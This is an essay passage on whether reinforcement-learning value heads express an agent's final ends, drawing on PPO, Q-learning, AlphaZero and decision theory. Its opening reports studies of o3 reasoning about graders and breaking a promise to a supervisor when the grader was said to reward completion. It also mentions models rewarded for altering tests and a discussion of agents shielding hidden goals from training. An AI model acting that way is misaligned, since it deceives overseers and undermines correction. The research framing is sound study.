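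Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI, examined the model's written reasoning at successive points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Metagaming became more common as training progressed, on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. The rise also appeared in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning didn't explain it. In one test the model wrote that it had to decide what to answer to maximize the final reward.

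Reasoning of this kind doesn't show that reward guides the model. In the same test, mentions of reward and oversight increased over training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended about where it began. A model's actions may not match what it writes about graders, so a better test is to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran this test on versions of o3 saved during the same training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could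 finish only by using a tool it had promised a supervisor never to use.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and in both versions the model moved toward the grader's preference and away from the leadership's. A second honesty test gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also used documents about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or the law, but its choices between those other authorities changed much less. A general increase in how readily the model absorbed new documents would not produce this pattern.

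The method is like convincing Yudkowsky's brother that penicillin causes pneumonia. By that test, single quotation marks are plainly not a final end for late o3. Finishing the task and keeping a promise don't seem to be final ends strong enough to outweigh the grader's approval, because the model usually gives up either one when it believes the grader rewards the other. Choosing honesty over completion to satisfy a grader is also close to the behaviour in Turner's definition, which is getting reward without completing the task. The 9% calls for some caution because Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in both conditions, but this can't explain the gap between the conditions.

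These results count against a confident version of Turner's first conclusion, at least for language models. They fit Byrnes's wording well, because the strength of the effect varies widely. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks where altering the tests earned reward. On one measure of coding style, the shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

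None of this shows that reward is a final end either. A model might seek a grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid having its other goals changed by further training, and Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both. In one comparison that bears on the difference, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would stop its deployment. Its reasoning about evaluation increased over training. It did not increase when they said instead that a low score would stop deployment. This might mean that the model was reasoning about grades as a means to being deployed, although a conflict between scoring well and being deployed would also give any model more to reason about.

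In a discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, a reader asked about ordinary work such as fixing bugs. The reply was that the model's reasoning there often focuses just as much on what the grader might check, but that this doesn't show whether its interest is instrumental. A commenter on *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* doubts that such behaviour involves pursuing a goal at all. The commenter argues that Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, almost never acts on an observation that would matter to it if it were trying to satisfy a user or fool a judge, and that its conduct looks more like giving in to an urge. For late o3, Højmark and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with an urge unaffected by beliefs about the grader, but they don't rule out a learned tendency to do whatever seems to be rewarded, without any further end.

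Both studies examined what models write and do, which the policy determines. A value head trained alongside such a policy could give weight to "the grader will approve" because approval predicts return, whether or not the policy pursues approval.

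## How a value estimate comes to guide action

Designers connect a value head to an agent's actions in several ways, so the same change to the same weight can reverse an agent's choice in one system and leave it unchanged in another.

To compare them, take the earlier choice at the start of the key-and-chest task, between a key worth 0.90 and a coin worth 0.92 that ends the episode. With a third feature for the coin, the head computes

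V̂ = 0.81 + 0.09·key + 0.10·chest + 0.11·coin

The constant is based on the assumption that the agent has nearly always taken the key so far, which matters only for the first arrangement below. Now someone raises the key's weight by 0.05, to 0.14. The estimate for holding the key rises to 0.95. The estimate for the open chest rises to 1.05, because the agent still has the key there.

| Arrangement | What selects the action | Effect of the raised weight at deployment |
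|---|---|---|
| PPO with separate networks | The policy | None |
| Q-learning | The highest estimate | The agent takes the key instead of the coin |
| Tree search | A search that uses the head to score the positions where it stops | The agent takes the key instead of the coin, unless the search reaches the end of the episode |
| Shared layers with a policy head | The policy head | None, unless training resumes |

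### A critic that trains the policy

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The policy first acts for a fixed number of steps. For each action, the trainer then computes an advantage, which estimates how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The simplest version is

δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

Training makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely. In PPO, once an action's probability has changed by a set proportion, such as 20%, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective.

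The value estimate affects the policy only through the advantage used in training. The finished policy runs without it, so the trainer can delete the critic after training if the policy and critic are separate networks, as they were in Schulman and colleagues' simulated robotics tasks. Raising the key's weight then, even by 50, wouldn't change the policy's actions.

Raising the weight in the middle of training, by contrast, changes which action the policy moves toward. Before the change, going to the key has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.81 = 0 and going to the coin has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.92 − 0.81 = 0.018, so training moves the policy toward the coin. With the raised weight, the key's advantage becomes 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.81 = 0.045, and training moves the policy toward the key.

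How much of this error reaches the policy depends on how much weight the advantage estimate gives to later steps. PPO implementations often use the generalized advantage estimator, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) presented in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The estimator adds up the δ of this step and all later ones, multiplying by γλ for each step of delay, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With λ = 0, only the first δ counts. With λ = 1, the sum reduces to the observed return minus V̂(s), and errors in V̂ don't bias the training, although the advantages become noisier.

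In the example, the raised weight gives the agent 0.045 on reaching the key, then takes away 0.005 on the way to the chest and 0.05 when the episode ends and the key stops counting. With λ = 1, the discounted losses are 0.0045 and 0.0405, which cancel the gain exactly. A smaller λ shrinks the losses but not the gain, so the key keeps an unearned advantage of about 0.004 at λ = 0.95 and the full 0.045 at λ = 0. Training favours the key over the coin whenever λ is below about 0.76.

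The critic is also learning, so its error would normally shrink as the policy changes. But the policy keeps whatever it has already learned from that error. In this arrangement, a weight in the value head can give a feature motivational force that outlasts the value head.

### Training without a value head

Some reinforcement learning methods for language models do not use a value head. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for its reasoning model R1 in 2025, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

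The same method would work for the key and the coin. Suppose an agent runs four episodes from the start, taking the key twice and the coin twice. The discounted return is 0.81 for each key episode and 0.828 for each coin episode. The average is 0.819, so the key falls 0.009 below it and the coin 0.009 above. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, also 0.009, gives −1 and +1. Training then moves the policy toward the coin, and it uses no estimate of the key's value that could push the policy the wrong way.

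Critics remain in use alongside such methods. *Start Classifying* proposed its new way of training them for language models in 2026, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) presents PPO in its usual form, with a critic loss next to the policy's objective. But the argument about what a value head's weights express doesn't apply to a model trained only with GRPO. If a feature such as "the tests pass" influences that model's actions, it does so through the policy.

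### Taking the action with the highest estimate

In Q-learning, the network estimates the value of each available action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so there is no separate policy to train. The agent also makes occasional random choices during training. *Solving Sokoban with forward-backward reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the general approach as learning the optimal value function from experience and computing the policy from it.

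At the start of the key-and-chest task, the estimate for taking the key is 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, and for taking the coin it is 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828. The agent isn't holding the key yet, so "key held" is 0 and its weight has no effect on this choice. The network needs a feature such as "key within reach", with a separate weight for each action. If someone adds 0.05 to that feature's weight for taking the key, that action's estimate rises to 0.86, and the agent takes the key. Its expected return falls from 0.828 to 0.81.

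Raising the weight of "key held" equally for every action would do much less. Once the agent has the key, the estimate for opening the chest would rise from 0.90 to 0.95 and the estimate for wandering from 0 to 0.05. Adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change their order, so the agent would still open the chest. The higher weight could still affect earlier choices if training continued, because Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state to build its target. The target for taking the key would become 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, more than the coin's 0.828, until further training corrected the estimate for opening the chest.

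Whether the change is large enough to affect the agent's choice depends on the alternatives. If the coin gave a reward of 0.97, its estimate would be 0.873, and the agent would take the coin despite the raised weight. An observer who saw only that choice might conclude that the key had no special importance to the agent.

Overestimates are also easier to correct than underestimates. An agent that overrates the key takes it, gets less than the estimate, and learns from the difference. If the key were better but the agent rated it below the coin, the agent would keep taking the coin and would discover its mistake only if it happened to try the key at random.

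### Scoring the edge of a search

AlphaZero's network has a policy head, which gives each move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the value of the position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program uses both. The program simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each point in a line, it favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the policy head rates as probable, and that have led to good positions so far. When a line reaches a position that is new to the search, the value head scores it, and the program passes the score back along the line (*MiniZero*, 2023). A move's value is the average score of the positions the search reached through it, and the program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.

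When a line of play reaches the end of the game, AlphaZero uses the actual result instead of an estimate. The table shows how much this matters for a simple search in the key-and-chest task. In this search, the agent knows the rewards and follows each line to a fixed depth. If it stops before the end, it uses the estimate from the value head with the raised weight.

| Steps searched | Where the key line stops | Value of going for the key | Value of going for the coin | Choice |
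|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key held | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.828 | Key |
| 2 | Chest open | 0.81 × 1.05 = 0.851 | 0.828 | Key |
| 3 | End state | 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 | 0.828 | Coin |

Searching one step further barely helps, because the agent still has the key after the chest is open, so the same error recurs. The error disappears only when the search reaches the end. Gwern's account of AlphaZero as a system that eventually corrects its estimates fits the third row, and Turner's doubt about searches that rely on a learned score fits the first two.

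Averaging slows the correction. If each simulation through the key goes one step further than the last, the first two contribute 0.855 and 0.851, and later ones contribute the exact 0.81. The average falls below the coin's 0.828 only on the fifth simulation. In chess the end is usually much further away. Nearly every line searched from an opening position stops long before checkmate, so the head's weights can have a large effect on the choice of move there, though they may have none two moves from checkmate.

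The weights in the 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish, as Silver and colleagues describe it, were easy to inspect. Programmers chose features such as king safety and having both bishops, and gave each a weight through manual and automatic tuning. The program then added up the weighted features, just as the key-and-chest head combines φ and w. The weight on having both bishops could affect which line Stockfish preferred, but the program would still give up a bishop if its search found a forced win. A feature with a fixed weight could therefore have motivational force in one position and lose it in another.

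*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which removes the exact check on value estimates. MuZero doesn't have the rules of the game. It learns to predict rewards, values and its own policy from hidden states, which are internal summaries that need not match the real situation. Its search uses the network's value estimate even at finished positions, where AlphaZero uses the actual result, and can continue past the end of a game. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports such impossible continuations in search trees for the board game Gomoku, more often near the end of a game and in larger searches.

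For the overrated key, this could make the error last much longer. Suppose MuZero correctly predicts the chest's reward and has learned a value of 0 for the end state, but its hidden state still contains the "key held" feature. The raised weight then adds 0.05 to that value after the episode is over. A three-step search values the key at 0.81 + 0.73 × 0.05 = 0.846, still above the coin. The search would have to run ten steps, seven of them past the end of the episode, before the discount reduced the error enough to change the choice.

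A search can also give a value network its first influence over action. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained an agent on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, until it solved close to 60% of levels. The researchers then fitted a separate value network to 100 million pairs of game images and returns recorded from this agent. The network only predicted the agent's returns until they used it to score positions in a tree search that took the action with the highest estimate. Its weights could then affect which box the system pushed, although its training had not changed.

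Search can also pass this influence on to a policy. AlphaZero and MuZero train their policy heads to match the choices of the search, so a policy head can learn preferences that came from errors in the value head. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a trained MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing from the policy alone. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. A policy could absorb a mistaken preference for keys in the same way.

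### Heads that share layers

AlphaZero's policy and value heads read features from the same layers, as they do in many PPO systems. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this design is especially common when the input is an image. Features learned for one head can help the other, but the two losses may push the shared layers in different directions. Schulman and colleagues' PPO paper combines the losses into a single objective for such networks, with a coefficient that sets the weight of the value error.

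If the policy head chooses the action, raising the key's weight in the value head doesn't immediately change what the agent does. The policy head has its own weight for the key, which could be large when the value head's is zero, or the reverse, so the value head's weights don't show which features influence the agent's actions. But both heads read the feature itself, so if someone set "key held" to 1 before the agent had picked up the key, the value estimate would rise and the agent might go to the chest.

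If training resumes, the raised weight can affect the policy indirectly, through the feature that the value and policy heads share. The estimate for holding the key is 0.05 too high, and the value loss corrects it by changing both the weight and the feature. Suppose only these two can change, at equal step sizes, and the weight starts at 0.14 and the feature at 1. When their product reaches the correct 0.09, the weight is about 0.091 and the feature about 0.994, so the policy head's input has hardly changed. If the weight had started at 1 and the feature at 0.14, the overestimate would have been the same, but the feature would fall by about a third, to about 0.091. The policy head would then respond much less to the key until its own weights adjusted. The value estimates are identical in the two networks, so we can't tell from them how much correcting the error will change the policy.

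### Acting as the value head expects

If the critic determines which actions count as better than usual, an agent might be able to keep training from changing it by matching the critic's predictions. Alex Turner suggests this in a thread on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. Ngo, an AI researcher, had described an agent with a hidden goal that seeks high reward during training so that training will leave the goal alone. Turner replies that the agent needn't seek high reward. He gives the example of an agent trained with PPO that gets reward for going to see dogs. It could keep its learned inclinations without seeking out a huge number of dogs. It could "tread water" by seeing dogs about as often as its value head implies, in situations like those where it saw them before.

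Ngo answers that this depends on whether the actor and the critic have the same goals, though he says he is confused about how to reason about it. If they are separate models, the critic will most likely recognize treading water as worse than usual and give it a negative advantage. If they are two copies of one model, the result depends on how easily they can coordinate and on whether each copy's goals refer to itself. For example, two copies that each want *themselves* to see dogs have different goals. If they are two heads on shared layers, they might act as one agent. The critic's estimates would then not need to match past experience, and the two heads could steer their own training in strange directions.

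The coin example helps explain the first case. Suppose an agent has always taken the coin, so the critic's estimate for the start is 0.828, and then switches to the key. The key's advantage is 0.81 − 0.828 = −0.018, so training discourages the switch, as Ngo says. But the critic also learns from the new returns. If the agent keeps taking the key anyway, the estimate for the start falls to 0.81, the key's advantage becomes 0, and the policy stops changing. Treading water can therefore work even with a separate, accurate critic, once the critic has adjusted.

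It works only while the agent never tries anything better. A single visit to the coin would have an advantage of 0.018 and make the coin more likely next time. Matching the critic's estimate on average doesn't keep the policy from changing. If an agent with the key opens the chest half the time, the correct estimate at that point is 0.45. Each success has an advantage of 0.45 and each failure −0.45. These average to zero, but both push the policy toward opening the chest. To avoid change, the agent would have to make the result of every action match the critic's estimate, and PPO often includes a bonus for varied behaviour, which makes this harder.

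The third case is harder to assess because it assumes that the value head has its own goals or shares the actor's. The value loss doesn't train the head to protect anything, and sharing layers with the actor doesn't mean that the head has the actor's goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which the actor and the critic learned different proxies for the goal.

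### Looking for value inside a policy

A policy network might compute something like a value estimate even without a value head. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for such an estimate in agents they had trained with PPO to play Pong. They used probes, which are small models for estimating a quantity from a network's internal activity. They focused on the most capable of their agents with separate policy and value networks.

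Dumas and colleagues trained their first kind of probe without examples of correct values. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the value of a situation for one player should be the negative of its value for the other. They trained the probe to find a quantity with this property, adding a term to stop it from outputting zero everywhere. The probe succeeded in the late layers of the value network. In the policy network, it found which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching. Both of these also reverse when the players swap places, so the property wasn't enough to single out value.

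The second kind of probe, trained on the value head's outputs, did detect value in the policy network. Dumas and colleagues present this as an early exploration and didn't measure how accurate the probes were. The value head's outputs were also a poor training target, because they stayed close to even in most situations until the ball had passed a player.

Even when a probe of this kind is accurate, the probe rather than the network might be calculating the value. Suppose a policy network computes "key held" and "chest open" only to choose where to go next. A probe trained on correct values would learn the weights 0.09 and 0.10 and predict every value perfectly, although the network never adds the two features. The probe's accuracy would show that the network contains the information needed to estimate value, but not that the network makes the estimate.

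Klassert, another member of the team, outlined a way to train the probe in games without an opponent, by making it satisfy the Bellman equation. One test would be to plan with the probe's values and check whether the resulting behaviour matched the policy's. A commenter objected that using the true reward to train the probe would be "cheating". This objection is reasonable because a probe trained on the designer's reward will tend to find the designer's values wherever the features allow it, regardless of what the agent is pursuing.

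To show that the agent uses an estimate, researchers have to change it and see whether the agent's actions change. Work on Sokoban comes closer to this, though it studies plans rather than values. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) found an internal plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and has a causal effect on them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) traced how a Sokoban network builds such plans, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Negative activity spreads back along a failing plan and removes its last few steps, so that another can take its place. This activity steers the network away from bad plans, as a low value estimate might, but it isn't necessarily a prediction of return.

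The same doubt would apply to a successful experiment on value. Suppose researchers found a quantity in the policy network, raised it for the key, and saw the agent take the key instead of the coin. The quantity would have motivational force, but it might only rank the options rather than forecast return. Doubling every number would leave the agent's choices the same but make a forecast of return inaccurate. Even an accurate forecast, like a value head's output, wouldn't distinguish final ends from instrumental ones. As the commenter on the Pong work also suggested, finding out what a system wants may require finding out what it believes.

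## Final ends and salient properties in decision theory

Decision theorists disagree about how to separate what an agent wants from what it believes. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, much like Yudkowsky's typed system, assigns utilities to outcomes and probabilities to states of the world, and combines the two into an expected utility for each act. In Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the agent's beliefs and desires are both about propositions, and an act is just a proposition that the agent can choose to make true. Jeffrey's theory has no separate list of outcomes that the agent wants for their own sake.

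A value head also gives one kind of number to everything it evaluates. If an agent can be rational by Jeffrey's standards even when nothing marks any of its desires as final, then the lack of such a mark in a value head isn't evidence that everything it evaluates is a means.

### Desirability with no smallest parts

Jeffrey measures how much an agent wants a proposition with a single quantity, desirability. For any propositions A and B that can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of theirs, weighted by probability:

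Des(A or B) = [P(A)·Des(A) + P(B)·Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.45 to getting the key and opening the chest, and 0.05 to getting the key and leaving the chest shut. The first has a desirability of 1 and the second 0. These are the only two ways of getting the key, so getting it has a desirability of 0.45/0.50 = 0.90.

In Jeffrey's theory, the two ways of getting the key are propositions like any other, and the agent can divide them further. They are not final outcomes, although the calculation looks like an ordinary expected utility with two final outcomes. For example, the chest might contain gold with probability 0.8, and opening it might be worth 1.25 with gold and 0 without, so opening it is still worth 1 on average. The agent could then divide the gold case by whether the gold is real or fake, and so on.

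The usual version of the theory uses an atomless algebra, a collection of propositions in which each one divides into more specific ones without end. The standard justification is that any way a proposition could be true can be divided in two by how some coin would land. Every desirability is then an average of other desirabilities, with no lowest level at which the theory simply assigns the numbers.

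Atomlessness is a technical assumption used to prove the theory's main theorem, so it can't show that real agents have no final ends. But dropping it wouldn't give the theory any final ends, because the smallest propositions in a finite algebra describe complete possible worlds. A world in which the agent opens the chest also contains the key, the walls and everything else, and the world's desirability doesn't show which of its features the agent wants.

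Two agents can therefore agree on the desirability of the key for quite different reasons:

| Proposition | Probability, given the key | Desirability for an agent that wants open chests | Desirability for an agent that wants keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key held, chest opens | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Key held, chest stays shut | 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Key held | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The rows above the last one do distinguish the agents, which suggests defining a final end as a proposition that is equally desirable in every way it could come true. The key passes this test for the second agent and fails it for the first. But nearly everything that people want for its own sake fails too. The brother in Yudkowsky's example wants his sister to live, but not if saving her creates a black hole. Some propositions also pass when they shouldn't. For the first agent, "key held and chest opens" is worth 1 however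 it comes true, although the key contributes nothing.

Varying one thing while holding the others fixed works better. If the first agent finds an open chest just as desirable without the key as with it, then it wants the key only because of the key's connection with the chest. But someone has to choose what to hold fixed. If gold is included, the agent turns out to want the chest only because of its connection with the gold, since an empty chest is worth nothing to it. So "final" can mean something in Jeffrey's theory, but it describes a pattern across many desirabilities, relative to a chosen set of distinctions.

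In Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent ranks only propositions to which it gives nonzero probability. If an agent is certain that the light shines exactly when the chest is open, it assigns no desirability to the light shining over a shut chest, so the theory has no answer to whether it wants the light or the open chest. A value head trained on the same regularity still produces an estimate for the light alone, because its weights determine one.

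Savage's theory has ultimate outcomes, but someone has to specify them, including every detail that affects how good they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who likes lemonade more on hot days. For this person, "I drink lemonade in hot weather" may be specific enough to be an outcome, but "I drink lemonade" is not. Whoever specifies the outcomes must already know what the agent cares about, so the outcomes can't be used to find that out.

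### Desirability and expected return

The value function closely resembles desirability if we read the discount factor as a chance of survival. With γ = 0.9, the episode has a 0.9 chance of continuing after each step and otherwise ends without reward. Holding the key then has a desirability of 0.9·1 + 0.1·0 = 0.90, and the starting state has one of 0.9·0.90 + 0.1·0 = 0.81, which are the same values the Bellman equation gives.

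We can also calculate the starting state's desirability by dividing its episodes into those that reach the chest's reward (probability 0.81) and those that end too soon (probability 0.19). The result is the same because Jeffrey's formula holds for any division of a proposition. Trainers can similarly use either bootstrapped targets or observed returns, which have the same expected value if the value estimates are accurate.

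The two quantities also treat evidence the same way. On the standard interpretation, which Savage suggested to Jeffrey, a proposition's desirability measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. For an agent that can't see the chest, the light is welcome news even though the light does nothing to open the chest. The value head likewise gives weight to a feature whether it causes high return or is only a sign of it.

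The Bellman equation defines a state's value as an immediate reward plus a discounted average of the values of the states that follow, while Jeffrey's formula contains only an average. A proposition's desirability can therefore never be higher than that of the best way for it to be true. By contrast, the open chest has a value of 1 even though only an end state worth 0 follows it.

Because of that term, a designer can use the reward rule to distinguish a coin that gives a reward of 0.9 from a key that is worth 0.90 only because of what follows, even though the head's output is the same for both. Recovering the difference from the head's estimates with the implied-reward calculation also requires knowing the discount factor, the policy and what follows each state. Even then, the distinction is about what the designer rewards, and if Turner is right, a trained agent may want something else.

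Reading γ as a chance of survival is also optional, so the discount can reflect either a belief or a preference. One agent might believe that every step carries a 10% risk of the episode ending, and not mind waiting. Another might be certain that the episode will continue, but care 10% less about the chest for each step of delay. Both agents give the key a value of 0.90 and the starting state a value of 0.81.

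Jeffrey's theory has a similar gap. In the 1960s the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences meeting certain conditions always fit some combination of probabilities and desirabilities. But as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, the same preferences can fit more than one probability function, and these can differ even on which of two propositions is more likely. Savage's theory does yield unique probabilities, but it requires preferences over nonsensical acts, such as one that results in drinking lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. James Joyce proposes adding assumptions about the agent's beliefs directly, instead of extracting them from preferences. For a network, this would mean finding out what it predicts separately from what it chooses.

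Desirability also has a zero point that value lacks. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), a paper on the relation between desires and beliefs about what is good, explains that Jeffrey sets the desirability of a tautology at zero, since a statement that must be true is no news. In the key-and-chest task, this means subtracting the agent's expected return at the start, 0.81. Getting the key then has a desirability of 0.09, opening the chest 0.19, and having the episode end before the key −0.81. The good and bad news about the key cancel out in expectation, because 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.1 × 0.81. The key's weight in the value head is also 0.09, since it measures the same change in expected return.

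Once the agent knows it has the key, the key's desirability falls to 0 and the chest's to 0.10, while the value estimate for holding the key stays at 0.90. In general, a proposition's desirability approaches that of a tautology as the agent becomes certain of it. Even an agent that wanted keys above all else would assign a desirability of 0 to having one once it was sure it did. So we can't infer indifference from a desirability of 0 on Jeffrey's scale, or a final end from a high one.

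The same paper bears on whether one number can be both a forecast and a desire. In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis argued that a rational agent's desire for a proposition can't always equal its belief that the proposition is good. His argument assumes that learning A doesn't change how desirable A is. If desire always equals belief, then learning A can't change the probability that A is good either. Suppose A and "A is good" are independent and each has a probability of 0.5. If the agent then learns that at least one of them is true, the probability that A is good rises to 0.67, but its probability given A is still 0.5, so learning A would now change it.

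Lewis assumed that learning A leaves its desirability unchanged, but in Jeffrey's theory, which he was using, learning A moves its desirability to the zero point. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* defends a more flexible link, in which rational desires match the expected degree of goodness. This is consistent with Bayesian decision theory as long as the content of propositions about goodness can change when the agent learns something. A value estimate is also an expectation, of return, so it can be a forecast and still track what an agent wants. But the thesis only concerns which desires a rational agent would have given its beliefs, so it doesn't imply that a forecast is a desire.

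### Preferences based on properties

Jeffrey's theory takes an agent's preferences as given. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List try to explain where preferences come from, and their theory looks much more like a value head that reads features.

In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) describe an agent that pays attention to only some properties of its options. The properties that its preferences depend on are *motivationally salient*, and the set of them is the agent's motivational state. The agent also has a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties. The agent prefers one option to another exactly when the weighing relation ranks the first option's salient properties above the second's.

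Their example is a choice among four cakes, each either sweet or not and either healthy or not. The weighing relation ranks sweet and healthy first, then only healthy, then only sweet, then neither.

| Salient properties | Resulting preferences |
|---|---|
| Sweet and healthy | Sweet healthy cake, then plain healthy cake, then sweet unhealthy cake, then plain unhealthy cake |
| Sweet only | Either sweet cake over either plain cake |
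| Healthy only | Either healthy cake over either unhealthy cake |
| Neither | No preference |

Someone who thinks only about sweetness prefers the sweet, unhealthy cake to the plain, healthy one. Once health becomes salient, for example after a bout of gallstones, they reverse this preference, even without learning anything new about the cakes. Yudkowsky's brother, by contrast, changes his mind about penicillin only when his beliefs about its effects change.

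Two axioms describe preferences of this kind. The first is that an agent is indifferent between options with the same salient properties. The second is that when a new property becomes salient, the agent's preference between two options stays the same if neither has that property. Dietrich and List prove that, if the possible motivational states are suitably related, the axioms hold exactly when a single weighing relation accounts for the agent's preferences in every motivational state. This relation stays constant, while the agent's preferences change with the properties the agent attends to.

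### Features as salient properties

A value head fits this description if states are the options and features are the properties. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) discuss a special case in which each property has a numerical weight and the agent prefers the option with the larger total. They give a weight of 2 to "health care is available to everyone" and 1 to "health care is cheap for me". The key-and-chest head likewise gives its features weights of 0.09 and 0.10.

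In this special case, a property always counts for or against an option by the same amount. A value head made of a small network might instead give weight to a second key only when a second chest remains, so whether the key counts in a state's favour would depend on the state's other features. Dietrich and List's general theory allows for this dependence.

States with the same features always get the same estimate, so the first axiom holds. If a head has no feature for a weld, it gives the same estimate, 0.90, to holding a key beside a welded chest and holding one beside a working chest. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, distinguish between an option as an outside observer describes it and as the agent perceives it, and in this example only the observer's description includes the weld.

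But the head meets the axiom trivially, because any function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. A head with random weights would meet it too, as would a thermostat, which responds in the same way to any two rooms at the same temperature. Dietrich and List acknowledge a version of this point. They consider three accounts of what makes a proposition motivating: the agent can distinguish the cases where it is true, attends to it, or understands what it would be like for it to be true. On the first two accounts, they write, the axiom is "true almost by definition". It is a substantial claim about psychology only on the third account, and it is unclear what this kind of understanding would be in a network.

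The axiom becomes testable when someone specifies the properties without looking at what the network computes. For example, the hypothesis that a head responds only to keys, chests and walls would be false if changing the floor's colour changed its estimate. Dietrich and List give a simple test of this type. An agent with at most three salient properties, each either present or absent, can sort its options into at most eight levels of preference, so a ninth level would refute the hypothesis that the agent has only those properties. In their work on context-dependence, they also caution against allowing every logically possible property into an explanation, since an account with no limit on its properties could fit almost any choices.

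Value training can violate the second axiom. In the version of the task with a coin worth 0.92, suppose the head has features for the key and the coin but not for the chest. It can't distinguish holding the key from having opened the chest, because the agent has the key in both states. Trained on equal numbers of observed returns of 0.90 and 1, the head values both states at 0.95 and ranks the key above the coin. If it is retrained with a feature for the open chest, its estimate for holding the key falls to 0.90, below the coin's 0.92. The preference between the key and the coin has reversed, although neither option has an open chest.

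Switching off a feature without retraining wouldn't have this effect. Setting the chest's weight to zero in the full head leaves the key at 0.90 and the coin at 0.92. Dietrich and List's picture of constant weights and shifting attention therefore fits a head whose training is over. During training the weights change, which corresponds to a change in the weighing relation. Dietrich and List leave open whether anything like this happens when people deliberate.

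A trained value head also ranks combinations of features whose ranking its training did not determine. Dietrich and List show that an agent's preferences fix the weighing relation only for combinations that actually compete in some pair of options. For example, the light never shone over a shut chest during training, so training did not determine how to split the weight between the light and the chest. When an agent with the key meets this combination, a head with an even split estimates 0.95. A head that gives the light 0.30 and the chest −0.20 estimates 1.20, and opening the chest then lowers its estimate.

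None of this shows which salient properties are final ends. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, a person goes to a café because she craves coffee. One of her motivating reasons is that the café has coffee, but she presumably doesn't care about that for its own sake. In another, a policy maker supports an invasion because it would make oil cheap, and cheap oil is plainly a means to something else.

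In the 2016 paper, an "intrinsic" property is one that an option has whatever the circumstances of the choice, such as being a low-fat yoghurt. Being the cheapest yoghurt on the shelf is a relational property, because it depends on the other yoghurts. The word "intrinsic" could easily mislead here, because "key held" is intrinsic to a state in this sense whether or not the agent wants keys for their own sake.

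The theory comes closer to capturing final ends when its options are complete outcomes. Dietrich and List distinguish fundamental preferences, which are about fully described outcomes, from derived preferences, which are about uncertain prospects and change with information. A property that is salient in someone's fundamental preferences can't matter because of what might follow, since the description of the outcome already includes everything that follows. For the key-and-chest agent, the equivalent is to compare whole episodes. An agent with no final interest in keys would be indifferent between two episodes in which it opens the same chest at the same step, even if it still holds a key at the end of only one.

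A value head doesn't make this comparison, because it evaluates states partway through an episode and its estimate for each state already includes a forecast of what comes next. In Dietrich and List's terms, the states are prospects, so preferences based on the head's estimates look derived. Someone could still regard them as fundamental if the agent had no separate beliefs about what follows each state, but then the theory provides no way to choose between the two descriptions.

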